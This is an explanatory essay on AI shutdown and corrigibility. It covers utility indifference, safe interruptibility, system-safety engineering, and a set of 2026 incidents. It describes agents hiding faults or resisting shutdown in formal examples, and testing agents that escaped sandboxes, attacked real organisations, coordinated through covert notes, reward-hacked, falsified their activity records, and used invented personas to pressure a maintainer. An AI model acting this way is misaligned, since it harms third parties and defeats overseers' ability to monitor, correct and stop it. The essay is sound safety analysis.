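- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct or stop it as it changes itself or creates other systems. If it writes a second agent to handle backups, the second agent also obeys the shutdown command.

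An ordinary emergency stop meets only part of the first requirement. It can halt a machine, but it doesn't make the machine report when the stop is broken, and it can't halt a copy running elsewhere.

*Utility indifference*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, explains why writing a shutdown routine into the program would not be enough for an agent that can edit its own code. If the rest of the code still searches for ways to make more paperclips, and correctly predicts that the routine will lead to fewer paperclips, the search will favour deleting the routine.

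Soares and colleagues doubt two other simple remedies. One is to penalise deception, but an agent with a reason to mislead people would then look for ways to mislead them that the penalty's definition of deception does not cover. The other is to make the agent uncertain about its goal so that it learns the goal from people. In their deliberately crude example, an agent has to maximise people's inner satisfaction and must learn what satisfies them. It may learn which drugs satisfy people most and still resist anyone who tries to stop it from administering them. *The Off-Switch Game* later presented a formal model that gives more grounds for optimism about uncertainty.

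### Utility indifference

Soares and colleagues simplify the problem to an agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. A utility function gives every outcome a number, and the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by how likely each outcome is. One utility function, *U*<sub>N</sub>, measures how well the agent does its normal work, and another, *U*<sub>S</sub>, measures how well it shuts down.

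The obvious design, in which the agent uses *U*<sub>N</sub> if nobody presses the button and *U*<sub>S</sub> if somebody does, can give the agent a reason to influence whether the button is pressed. Suppose an agent running a factory expects 100 units of utility from normal work and finds a fault. If it reports the fault, there is a 20 percent chance that the operators will press the button. By giving up 5 units, it can hide the fault and cut that chance to 1 percent, or stage an alarming malfunction and raise it to 99 percent. If a clean shutdown is worth 10 units, reporting the fault has an expected utility of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 10 = 82 and hiding it has about 94, so the agent hides it. If the programmers raise the value of shutdown to 200 to prevent this, the agent does best by staging the malfunction.

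Utility indifference, an idea that Stuart Armstrong of Oxford introduced, pays the agent compensation for a press. The agent's utility after a press is *U*<sub>S</sub> + *f*(*a*), where *a* is the action it took beforehand and

*f*(*a*) = E[*U*<sub>N</sub> | no press, *a*] − E[*U*<sub>S</sub> | press, *a*].

E stands for expected value. The compensation equals the value the agent would have expected from normal work minus the value it expects from shutting down. For the honest action, normal work is worth 100 and shutdown is worth 10, so the compensation is 100 − 10 = 90 and the agent gets 100 whether or not anyone presses the button. Hiding the fault reduces the value of normal work to 95, so the compensation is 85 and the agent gets 95 either way.

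| Action | Chance of a press | Shutdown worth 10 | Shutdown worth 200 | With compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report the fault | 20% | 82 | 120 | 100 |
| Hide the fault | 1% | 94 | 96 | 95 |
| Stage a malfunction | 99% | 11 | 199 | 95 |

With compensation, the agent does best by being honest, whatever value the programmers choose for shutdown. It won't use any resources to change the chance that the button is pressed. If the button is pressed, the agent will still shut down properly, because the compensation is by then a fixed amount and the agent can gain only by doing well on *U*<sub>S</sub>. Setting the value of shutdown permanently at 100 would not achieve the same result, because if the agent's prospects later improved, it would again lose value by being shut down.

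The design fails the fourth requirement, though. Suppose the agent is writing control software for the factory's cranes, and including a stop command would lower its score for normal work from 100 to 99. Without the command, the cranes would go on swinging after a press, which *U*<sub>S</sub> scores at −1,000. The compensation then rises to 100 − (−1,000) = 1,100, so a press is still worth 100 to the agent. With the command, the agent would score 99 whether or not the button was pressed, so it leaves the command out, however much damage the cranes could cause. Arbital attributes the same failure in Armstrong's first proposal to the minus sign in the formula, because of which anything that makes a shutdown worse also increases the compensation.

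A stranger flaw is that the agent may arrange for the button to be pressed whenever it has bad luck. In an example from Soares and colleagues, the agent gets 10 units if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it only watches. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent expects 10 from normal work given no press, and the compensation guarantees it the same 10 after a press. The agent therefore builds the arm, although the arm doesn't affect the coin. An agent that could not reach its button might threaten to do damage whenever things went badly, so that people would press the button.

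Even a perfect formula would need a sound *U*<sub>S</sub>. An agent in charge of half-finished construction cannot safely stop everything at once, but if it stays on for days to make the site safe, it has not really shut down. Engineers who design safe states can help with this part, as they already do for aircraft and hydraulic arms. Soares and colleagues did not expect anyone to attach their button to a real machine, and they concluded that no proposal yet met all their requirements. A later paper, *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein 2024), instead defends giving a system shutdown as its goal, so that it would switch itself off if it escaped control. The paper argues that the system's incentive to manipulate people into stopping it is not so serious.

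### Safe interruptibility

An agent that learns by trial and reward can also come to avoid its off-switch through experience, without reasoning about it. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong looked for a way to let people interrupt such an agent repeatedly without teaching it to avoid interruptions.

Their example is a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it earns nothing for the trip. Trips therefore earn 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors, though nobody intended to teach it that. With a different layout, the same learning process could teach a robot to disable its off-switch.

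Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as temporarily replacing an agent's behaviour, as if the agent itself had chosen to stop. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, its learned behaviour approaches what would be best if nobody interrupted it again. Whether an agent meets this definition depends on a detail of its learning rule.

Q-learning, a standard method, keeps a table of values *Q*(*s*, *a*), each an estimate of the total reward that follows from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After a step that earns reward *r* and leads to situation *s*′, it moves the old estimate towards

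*r* + *γ* max<sub>*a*′</sub> *Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

where *γ*, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The maximum is the value of the best next action, whatever the robot actually does next. Engineers call such a method off-policy because it learns about one way of behaving while following another. A related method, Sarsa, is on-policy and uses the value of the action the robot really takes next.

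Suppose *γ* = 0.9 and the exercise ends once the robot has carried in a box, sorted one or been stopped. Stepping outside gives no reward in itself. Once outside, the robot gets a reward of 1 for carrying a box and 0 for stopping. When a person stops the robot in the rain, Q-learning still values the step outside at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, because carrying a box is still the best action there. Sarsa uses the forced stop and gets 0. Over many wet and dry days, Sarsa's estimate settles around 0.45, which is less than the 0.6 for sorting, so the Sarsa robot stays indoors while the Q-learning robot keeps going out. The Q-learning robot does learn that stopping gives no reward, but its estimate for stepping outside never takes into account the chance of being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by updating its estimates with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one.

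They also prove a version of the result for an idealised agent that no computer could run, but that would learn to act well in any deterministic world a computer could simulate. They offer it as a counterexample to the view that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown. It does refute the claim that high intelligence alone produces resistance, but Omohundro and Bostrom had claimed only that resistance is likely unless designers prevent it.

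The proofs behind the guarantee let the agent ignore some presses of the button at first. To learn the right values, the agent has to keep trying every action in every situation, and an interruption that always worked could prevent that. The chance that a press works approaches certainty only over time. On one schedule the proofs allow, the chance of ignoring a press after *t* steps can be as high as 1/log *t*, which is still about one in fourteen after a million steps. A factory emergency stop that failed this often would not pass inspection. A separate stop that cuts the power could cover the gap, but people would then be relying on an ordinary safeguard while the robot learns.

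Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the reward is correct, so their method does not help people correct a mistaken goal. They leave open whether it extends to policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly and do not need a table like the one in Q-learning. Developers now train many language models with such methods. Arbital points out that the agents in these proofs cannot modify themselves, so the proofs do not cover whether an agent would keep its own shutdown routine.

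## The view that safety engineering is the right discipline but an off-switch is a small part of it

System-safety engineers agree with Pinker and LeCun that AI needs good engineering, but they consider the off-switch a minor part of it. They want developers to first work out how the whole system, including the people who run it, could cause harm, and then design it so that little of that harm can happen. The off-switch is for the cases the developers missed.

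### What the standard for emergency stops requires

*Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015), the International Organization for Standardization's standard for emergency stops, classes the emergency stop as a "complementary protective measure" and forbids designers to substitute it for other safeguards. An earlier edition (ISO, 1996) called it a backup. A person has to notice the danger, decide to act and reach the button, and by then a robot arm may already have hit someone.

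The standard requires an emergency stop to work at all times, override every other function and take only one human action. Resetting it must not start the machine again. Stopping must not create new hazards, and nobody should have to think through the consequences before pressing the button. The standard exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

An AI agent's off-switch could easily fail ISO 13850's requirement about consequences. Suppose an agent starts to behave oddly halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new database. The administrator has to weigh whether a half-moved database is worse than a misbehaving agent. She can press the button without thinking only if someone has designed the move so that it can stop at any point. ISO 13850 covers machinery and doesn't bind AI developers, but the same reasoning applies to them, and most of the work of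 making a stop safe is in designing the rest of the system.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine used in US and Canadian hospitals in the 1980s. Leveson and Turner reported in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993) that it gave six people massive overdoses, some of them fatal, between June 1985 and January 1987. Nancy Leveson, now at MIT, is a pioneer of system safety, and the accidents remain a standard case in the field.

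The machine could treat patients with a weak beam of electrons, which magnets spread out, or with X-rays, which it made by firing a much stronger electron beam at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. If the machine fired the strong beam while the turntable was set for electrons, it could kill the patient, because nothing weakened the beam before it reached them.

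The earlier Therac-6 and Therac-20 used software mainly to make the machines more convenient to operate, according to Computing Cases' *System Safety*. On the Therac-20, separate circuits monitored the beam, and hardware interlocks kept it from switching on when the machine was in a dangerous configuration. The designers of the Therac-25 removed many of these interlocks and relied almost completely on software for safety.

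In lecture slides on the investigation, Feitelson attributes the overdoses to the software's race conditions in how it read the operator's input. A race condition is a fault in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, in 1986, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry to electrons within a few seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. The screen showed the correction, but part of the program kept the old setting. The machine fired the strong beam with the turntable set for electrons.

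The machine then paused by itself and displayed an error code. The overdose had taken less than a second, so the pause came too late. Operators were used to frequent minor faults and could resume treatment with a single key. The operator pressed it, and the patient received a second overdose.

The Therac-20's software had the same fault, but it only blew fuses because hardware interlocks kept the beam from turning on. Years of safe operation were therefore evidence that the interlocks worked, but not that the software was safe without them. The manufacturer's first safety analysis of the Therac-25 left out the software, according to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, a university course page, and when patients were hurt, investigators looked only at the hardware.

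In 1987 the manufacturer announced that it would add a circuit to detect an unsafe level of radiation and shut off the beam after a single pulse. Leveson and Turner describe this circuit as an independent mechanism that protects against many kinds of hardware failure and software error. Like the spending cap on an invoice-paying agent, it works without anyone knowing what has gone wrong. But the software had no model of the circuit and could not have tried to get round it, so the case is good evidence for independent limits but little evidence about whether they would hold against a capable agent.

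In *The Therac-25*, written thirty years after the accidents, Leveson warned that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use. Her warning applies even more to AI agents, whose safeguards are mostly software.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

Leveson and Turner think the Therac-25 was unusual in that coding errors played a part. Most computer-related accidents, they write, come from errors in the requirements, such as failing to provide for a particular situation. In those cases the program hurts someone while doing exactly what its designers specified, so hiring better programmers would not fix the problem.

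Leveson's system safety therefore uses analysis, design and management to deal with hazards throughout a system's life. It covers the machine, but also operators' habits, managers' incentives, and laws that affect how freely people report accidents. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology drew seven lessons for AI from Leveson's work. He returned to the subject in a reply to the International AI Safety Report, a review by 96 experts.

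In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) argues that the review confuses safety with a model's reliability. A very accurate facial recognition system can still do great harm if a government uses it to persecute a minority. An AI weather forecast can be wrong without endangering an aircraft, because pilots get fresh measurements and know how to handle sudden weather changes. High reliability is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for safety, which depends on how the parts of a system, including the people, work together.

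Dobbe also draws on what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. The strength of steel limits what a bridge builder can attempt, but software has no such physical limit, so developers keep adding features and patches until nobody understands the result. Dobbe considers large generative models an extreme case. He calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron and suggests that simpler systems built for one purpose may often be better in safety-critical settings.

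Dobbe is right that nobody can certify a model as safe for every use. But his own weather example suggests that a company may be able to show that a general model is safe for one job, inside a system that limits what it can do. His advice to use simpler systems resembles Drexler's proposal for separate services, and developers are free to ignore both.

In 2016, Kush Varshney, a machine-learning researcher at IBM, looked for machine-learning equivalents of four engineering strategies: designing hazards out, leaving a safety margin, failing safely, and guiding people through procedures and training. An off-switch helps with failing safely but does little for the other three. Using a model that people can inspect is one way to design hazards out, because they can remove a rule that makes no sense before anyone relies on it.

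### Hazard analysis of a kill command

Leveson's method for finding hazards is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. It has four steps.

1. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses.
2. They draw a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom, and what information comes back.
3. For each command, they ask whether harm could follow if nobody gives it, if someone gives it in the wrong circumstances, if it comes too early or too late, or if it lasts for the wrong length of time.
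4. They work out how each unsafe command could come about. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which turns the method into a guideline for AI, gives missing feedback and a mistaken picture of the situation as possible causes.

In 2023, the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf proposed that AI developers use STPA to study how a system's parts interact (Mylius, 2025, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*). Mylius found that developers of the most advanced models mentioned workshops, expert discussions and forecasting in their safety frameworks, but described no systematic way of finding hazards. STPA need not take much staff time. At Google, two engineers working part-time for five months used STPA to find defects, and estimated that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

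In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to a coding agent working inside an imaginary AI company reconstructed from public documents. The losses they list include people losing control over the company's own code and computers, and the hazards include safeguards that no longer match what the model can do.

The company's security team can send a command to kill the agent. The third step of STPA identifies several ways this command can go wrong. The team may never send it, or may send it while the agent is halfway through a repair. Carlucci and colleagues concentrate on a kill command that arrives after the agent has done the damage. The team might have seen the problem but had to wait for approval, or the warning might have sat in a queue. In both cases no component has failed, including the switch, so a check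 that looked only for broken parts would miss the problem.

An agent can take many actions during the delays. The public documents describe monitoring that takes about 30 minutes, and an agent that acts every five seconds would take 360 actions in that time.

Carlucci and colleagues also found that the published frameworks provide for pausing or restricting a system but don't name anyone with the authority to do it, although they do name someone who can widen a system's use before an audit. The analysis uses only public documents, and companies may have settled this internally. Carlucci and colleagues say they have not confirmed that any of the hazards occur in practice. Different analysts would probably have produced a different list, too. STPA is a disciplined way of looking for hazards, but it can't guarantee that analysts will find them all.

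### The arithmetic of layers

Engineers rarely rely on one safeguard. Suppose a sandbox, an automated monitor and a human reviewer stand between a coding agent and a company's live systems, and each fails once in every 100 times that it is needed. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with a probability of

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or once in a million.

Now suppose that 5 percent of each safeguard's failures have a common cause that defeats all three. The probability of such a failure is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. The other 95 percent of failures are still independent, and the probability that all three safeguards fail this way at once is 0.0095³, which is less than one in a million. The total is about 0.0005, or one in 2,000, which is about 500 times what it would be if all failures were independent.

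The table shows how long the company could expect to wait for a complete failure if it needed its safeguards 100 times a day.

| Safeguards | Failures with a common cause | Chance that all fail | Average time between complete failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 27 years |
| Three | 5% | About 1 in 2,000 | 20 days |
| Four | 5% | About 1 in 2,000 | 20 days |
| Three | 1% | About 1 in 10,000 | 100 days |

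A fourth safeguard is almost useless if it shares the weakness of the other three. An off-switch would share it if it relied on the same monitor to warn people when to press it. The company would gain much more by finding the common cause and removing most of it.

The 5 percent is an illustration, and nobody has published a measured figure for an AI company's safeguards. But Carlucci and colleagues identify a plausible common cause. In their imaginary company, one set of policies determines the agent's permissions, the monitor's alert thresholds, and the rules for human review. Over months, staff allow exceptions to save time, delete alarms that have never caught anything, and leave the review rules unchanged as the amount of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but together they weaken all the safeguards.

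The reviewer may not be independent of the agent either. She receives the agent's explanation along with its code, so she tends to check whether the two match and may not form her own view of the code. People also gradually come to judge the agent's later work partly by the tests and documentation it wrote earlier.

These weaknesses arise even if the agent isn't trying to evade anything. Carlucci and colleagues found them with a method that assumes everyone and everything is doing its best under imperfect conditions, and they warn that this assumption would fail if an agent adapted its behaviour to avoid the monitor. The figure of once in 2,000 has the same limit, because it is an average over ordinary occasions. An agent that could recognise when the safeguards were weak and wait for those moments would get through far more often.

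### What a learned model does not supply

Safety engineering needs a definition of safe behaviour, knowledge of how the parts fail, and safeguards that fail independently. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) write that traditional hazard analysis has worked best for systems that behave predictably, don't learn, and have explicitly programmed objectives. AI models may meet none of these conditions.

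Safe behaviour is hard to specify for a chatbot, so developers often rely on users' ratings instead. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes how a chatbot that learns to say what users approve of may learn to flatter their opinions. This happens because the developers specified only approval, which is a poor substitute for what they wanted.

The maker of a valve knows that it can stick open or stick shut, and can count how often each happens. Nobody has a similar list of the ways a language model can fail. Researchers discovered only after one system's release that it gave instructions for building bombs when people asked in Morse code. Even a good list can go out of date as soon as the model is updated, because the new version may fail in different ways while the monitors are still set up for the old one. It is also hard to make a monitor fail independently of the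 model if the monitor is another copy of it.

Engineers can sometimes supply all three from outside the model, as they do with a spending cap. Song and colleagues cite a principle from cybernetics that a controller generally needs to be at least as complex as what it controls. A spending cap can be much simpler than the model because it controls only one quantity. Nobody has a comparable limit for deception or bad advice, so to control those, engineers need to know something about the model itself.

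System-safety researchers don't claim to have solved alignment. Barrett and colleagues say that their framework does not address it. They also write that it is an open question whether the framework would work for AI with general abilities at or above the human level, and that there can't yet be any evidence either way.

### Whether AI safety is a branch of safety engineering

Some researchers go further and treat the whole field of AI safety as part of safety engineering. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue against this. They think any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI should count as AI safety, whatever its methods. If the field admitted only engineering methods, it would exclude arguments about instrumental convergence and proposals to license large training runs. They argue that the definition matters because it affects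 which projects get funded and which experts governments consult.

They also think the field should include work on bias, privacy and misinformation rather than concentrate on catastrophes. But they say that harm from autonomous AI agents has no analogue in traditional safety engineering.

Much of the disagreement is about how broad safety engineering is. Harding and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge that many of those who link AI safety to safety engineering claim only that AI developers should learn from it, which is compatible with Harding and Kirk-Giannini's own view. Leveson's version of safety engineering already includes law and politics, so it could accommodate a licensing scheme. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's objection is stronger for theoretical work. STPA can include an agent that disables its off-switch among the possible causes of an accident, but it doesn't show whether a capable agent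 would have a reason to do so. Aircraft engineers likewise depend on research outside hazard analysis, such as the study of how metals crack.

### Off-switches as research problems

The *Singapore Consensus*, a research agenda from an April 2025 meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries, combines the two approaches. Song and colleagues organise much of it around the usual steps of safety engineering, and they include the study of how AI systems interact with the organisations that run them. They list off-switches and overrides under conventional methods of intervention, meaning those that suit almost any AI system, but treat both as unfinished.

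The main problem with off-switches is making them work reliably, even for systems that run on many computers or, like a self-driving car, can't simply stop. Overrides are difficult because they have to keep the system safe without making it too slow to be useful. Requiring a person to approve every decision slows the system down, but if the system refers only low-confidence decisions to a person, that person won't see its high-confidence mistakes. Song and colleagues also want a way to measure how much control people actually have over a system.

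They put systems that might act to prevent their own shutdown under a separate heading, along with corrigibility and the containment of very capable AI. But these problems overlap with the conventional ones. Under emergency response, which they class as conventional, they call for ways to check that the mechanisms will withstand both human error and exploitation by increasingly capable AI systems. An engineer can test a stop button against human error by watching people use it, but to test it against a capable AI system, she also has to know what that system could do to the button and whether it would try.

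## Whether developers include the safeguards that rogue-AI scenarios are said to leave out

A safeguard only helps if somebody installs it and leaves it switched on. Pinker assumes people will do both. In a 2019 letter to the biologist Jerry Coyne, who published it on his blog, Why Evolution Is True, Pinker accused people who spread fear of AI of a "two-step" in which they first imagine "outlandish technologies without obvious safeguards" and then point out that we must have safeguards.

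Pinker's example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, so it turns all the matter it can reach into them. He agrees that such a machine might wreak havoc, and thinks that is why nobody would ever build one. He argues that engineers never design a complex technology to achieve one goal regardless of everything else, and writes, "Even my Cuisinart has a safety guard." He was writing about Stuart Russell, who worried about poorly designed AI systems but also listed five ways people would manage the risks. Pinker took the list as a sign that the fears had made little sense in the first place.

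Pinker claims that stories about rogue AI leave out safeguards any engineer would include, and that developers would in fact include them. Either claim could be true without the other.

### Safeguards in the stories

Pinker's charge that rogue-AI scenarios leave out ordinary safeguards is true of the paperclip machine as he describes it. Nobody tries to switch the machine off or limits how much wire it can buy. Steve Omohundro's chess robot lacks safeguards too, but Omohundro made their absence a condition of his claim, and he separately discussed how a system might get around some of them.

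Several other well-known examples include a safeguard and describe how it fails. Russell's coffee-fetching robot disables its off-switch, and Arbital's paperclip maker has reason to delete its shutdown routine. The system in Bostrom's treacherous turn passes its developers' tests, and the owner of Wiener's bottle factory has a working off-switch but learns too late that he should have used it. People can dispute whether a real system would behave like the robot or the paperclip maker, but that is a different objection from saying that the examples leave out the safeguard.

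Pinker is right that a story that leaves out safeguards can't show that anyone will build a machine without them. But such stories are usually meant to show what a goal alone would lead a system to do, much as a physics teacher ignores friction to show what gravity does.

His complaint about the two-step would be fair if engineers already knew how to build the missing safeguard, as they do for a food processor. But they may not know how to build an agent that accepts correction. Soares and colleagues tried to design one and concluded in 2015 that no proposal yet met all their requirements. An obvious need for a safeguard doesn't make the danger imaginary if nobody knows how to build the safeguard.

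### Safeguards that testers switched off

Pinker's 2019 claim about developers was a forecast. Since then, OpenAI, Anthropic, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, have published accounts of agents that went beyond what their operators intended. The table lists four incidents from 2026.

| Incident | Main safeguard | What became of it | Who noticed | How it ended |
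|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April to July | Test environment without internet access | Misconfigured, so agents had access | Anthropic, searching past records | Anthropic found the attacks afterwards; one agent had stopped by itself |
| OpenAI, July | Sandbox without internet access | Agents defeated it | OpenAI staff saw signs from May; Hugging Face announced the break-in | OpenAI stopped the tests and later shut down the model |
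| AISI, July | Sandbox around the agents; AISI allowed internet access | The sandbox held | AISI's security team | Staff ended all runs within an hour of the alert |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Block on live internet access, and an automatic stop | An agent found a gap, and the stop did not work | A human reviewer, after an alert | Staff stopped the run by hand |

All of these except the September incident happened during tests of hacking ability, which developers run before releasing a model to learn how much damage it could do if misused. One common test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The testers switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, because a filtered model would get a low score however skilled it was.

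The testers therefore removed existing safeguards, for a sensible reason. Anthropic believes that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what its agents did. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. It used them on many training runs and on most of its staff's coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face.

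Engineers know this problem from factory robots, whose safeguards may be off during programming and maintenance. Pinker's forecast assumes a finished product, but these agents were still being tested.

A defender of Pinker can correctly reply that every organisation kept some safeguards when it ran the agents. Each relied on some form of isolation to make up for the filters it had switched off, though this worked much better for some than for others.

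### Internet access by choice and by mistake

AISI gave AI agents access to the open internet in a hacking exercise because a human attacker would have it. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the person who approved changes. That person rejected the code.

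The agents could already reach the outside world without escaping AISI's sandbox, and none tried to break out of it or attack AISI's internal systems. On 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned actions began, the security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. The off-switch worked, and staff ended every run within an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had nothing designed to watch the exercise as it ran.

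AISI had not told the agents what they could do with their internet access, as OpenAI also says in its account of the runs. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the exercise look impossible to solve by legitimate means. But in others, an agent had the information it needed to solve the exercise as intended and still went outside the exercise.

AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Carlucci and colleagues had listed the same hazard, safeguards that no longer match what the model can do, in their study of an imaginary AI company. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access each time and is adding monitors that can block an action during a test.

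Anthropic meant to keep its agents off the internet and told them they were in a simulation with no internet access. But after a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment, the machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how agents then got into the systems of three real organisations, mostly through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords.

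The earliest of these attacks happened in April, and nobody noticed it for months. Anthropic started looking in July, after OpenAI had disclosed its own incident, and searched 141,006 runs to find the six involved. It stopped all its hacking tests on the day the search began. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not detected anything either.

The three models behaved differently when they came across signs that their targets were real.

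- Opus 4.7, the oldest, attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, and it never stopped for that reason.
- Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package in a public registry. It had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour before the registry's own security system removed it.
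- An unreleased research model broke into a company's application, worked out that the company had nothing to do with the exercise, and stopped.

Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools.) This seems fair for most of what happened. A model that has good reason to believe its environment is simulated will treat a real company as part of the simulation, and a correct network setting would have prevented all three break-ins whatever the models had learned. Anthropic's explanation is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which carried on after recognising that its target was real. The newest model's decision to stop is encouraging, but Anthropic warns that these were three isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison.

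Anthropic has promised closer monitoring and stricter checks on its suppliers after its AI models breached security during testing. The breaches also led to a temporary halt in training, according to a summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

### A sandbox that agents defeated

OpenAI's sandbox had no open connection of this kind. The company had tested the sandbox, but agents got out by finding flaws nobody had known about.

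The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access, but all of them could install software from a package store on OpenAI's network. The store could reach the internet to fetch packages. Agents exploited flaws in it to get online, and also used it to leave notes for one another. This was a common-cause failure at one of the world's leading AI companies, because a single shared service let agents bypass both the barrier to the internet and the barriers between them.

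OpenAI had several chances to stop them. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI gives these dates.

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the notes, and saw agents reaching the internet during training.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package store to exchange messages. The on-call responders advised that nobody needed to stop the run.
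- On 4 July, the agents' heavy use made the package store crash. OpenAI took it offline the next day, blocked the flaws it had found, and resumed hacking tests on 7 July.
- On 8 July, agents found another way onto the internet and started a new message board.
- Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face.
- On 19 July, a new alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests. The next day its staff linked the agents to the break-in, which Hugging Face had announced on 16 July.

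*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs. The decision that matters most for the argument about off-switches came on 27 June, when responders knew roughly what the agents were doing and could have stopped the run, but judged that they didn't have to. The leaders who handled the July outage did not realise that agents had been communicating, although another team had seen it in May. OpenAI therefore gave no stop command in June and gave one too late in July, which are two of the failures that Leveson's hazard analysis looks for.

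Stopping everything took longer than stopping the tests, because shutting down software spread over a large company's computers includes finding everything that is still running. Responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of models mainly responsible, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version.

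Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the agents in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the researchers are from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one is from Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Many agents had tasks that required them to exploit a flaw that could not be exploited. These agents looked for a way to cheat, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

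The agents already had a way to produce the right answers. They continued the attack because they expected the scorer to check how they had got those answers, but OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. Some agents wrote that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway, and others refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues also found that in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified parts of their own activity records, though only on a small scale. This matters because monitors that read such records are useful only if the records are accurate.

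Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices. Because there were more than a thousand transcripts, they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside their scope, so the account of who missed which warning comes from OpenAI itself, although it is unflattering to the company.

Training may have contributed by encouraging reward hacking, the developers' term for behaviour that earns a high score in a way they did not intend. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had become more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model, and that training had reinforced them. In the tests, the model then faced hard tasks with a lot of time to think and no acceptable way to give up.

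### The pauses and the September incident

OpenAI responded by pausing reward-based training for the latest models it intended to release and moving staff to security and safety in the meantime. Forlini (2026) reported the pause in August in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August.

OpenAI has also begun requiring chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reward training or evaluations, and it has set clearer rules about who can stop a run. After the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI eventually wants the most serious problems to trigger an automatic shutdown.

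On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions again. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* describes the agent's harmless task, which was to identify who had written a blog post. When its searches of a stored copy of the web failed, the agent tried to contact a public chatbot and was blocked. It then found a gap in the network filtering and reached the chatbot that way. It sent a test question, received the answer that the capital of France is Paris, and sent 18 more questions.

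The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, which left people unsure whether to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. That is five times the limit OpenAI had announced in August for its most severe alerts, though this alert may not have been one of those.

In the incident covered by TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI's automatic stop failed but the manual one worked. TechSpot's headline was that the kill switch had failed. Business Standard reports no sign that the agent interfered with either stop, so the incident is evidence about the reliability of OpenAI's stops, not about resistance to them.

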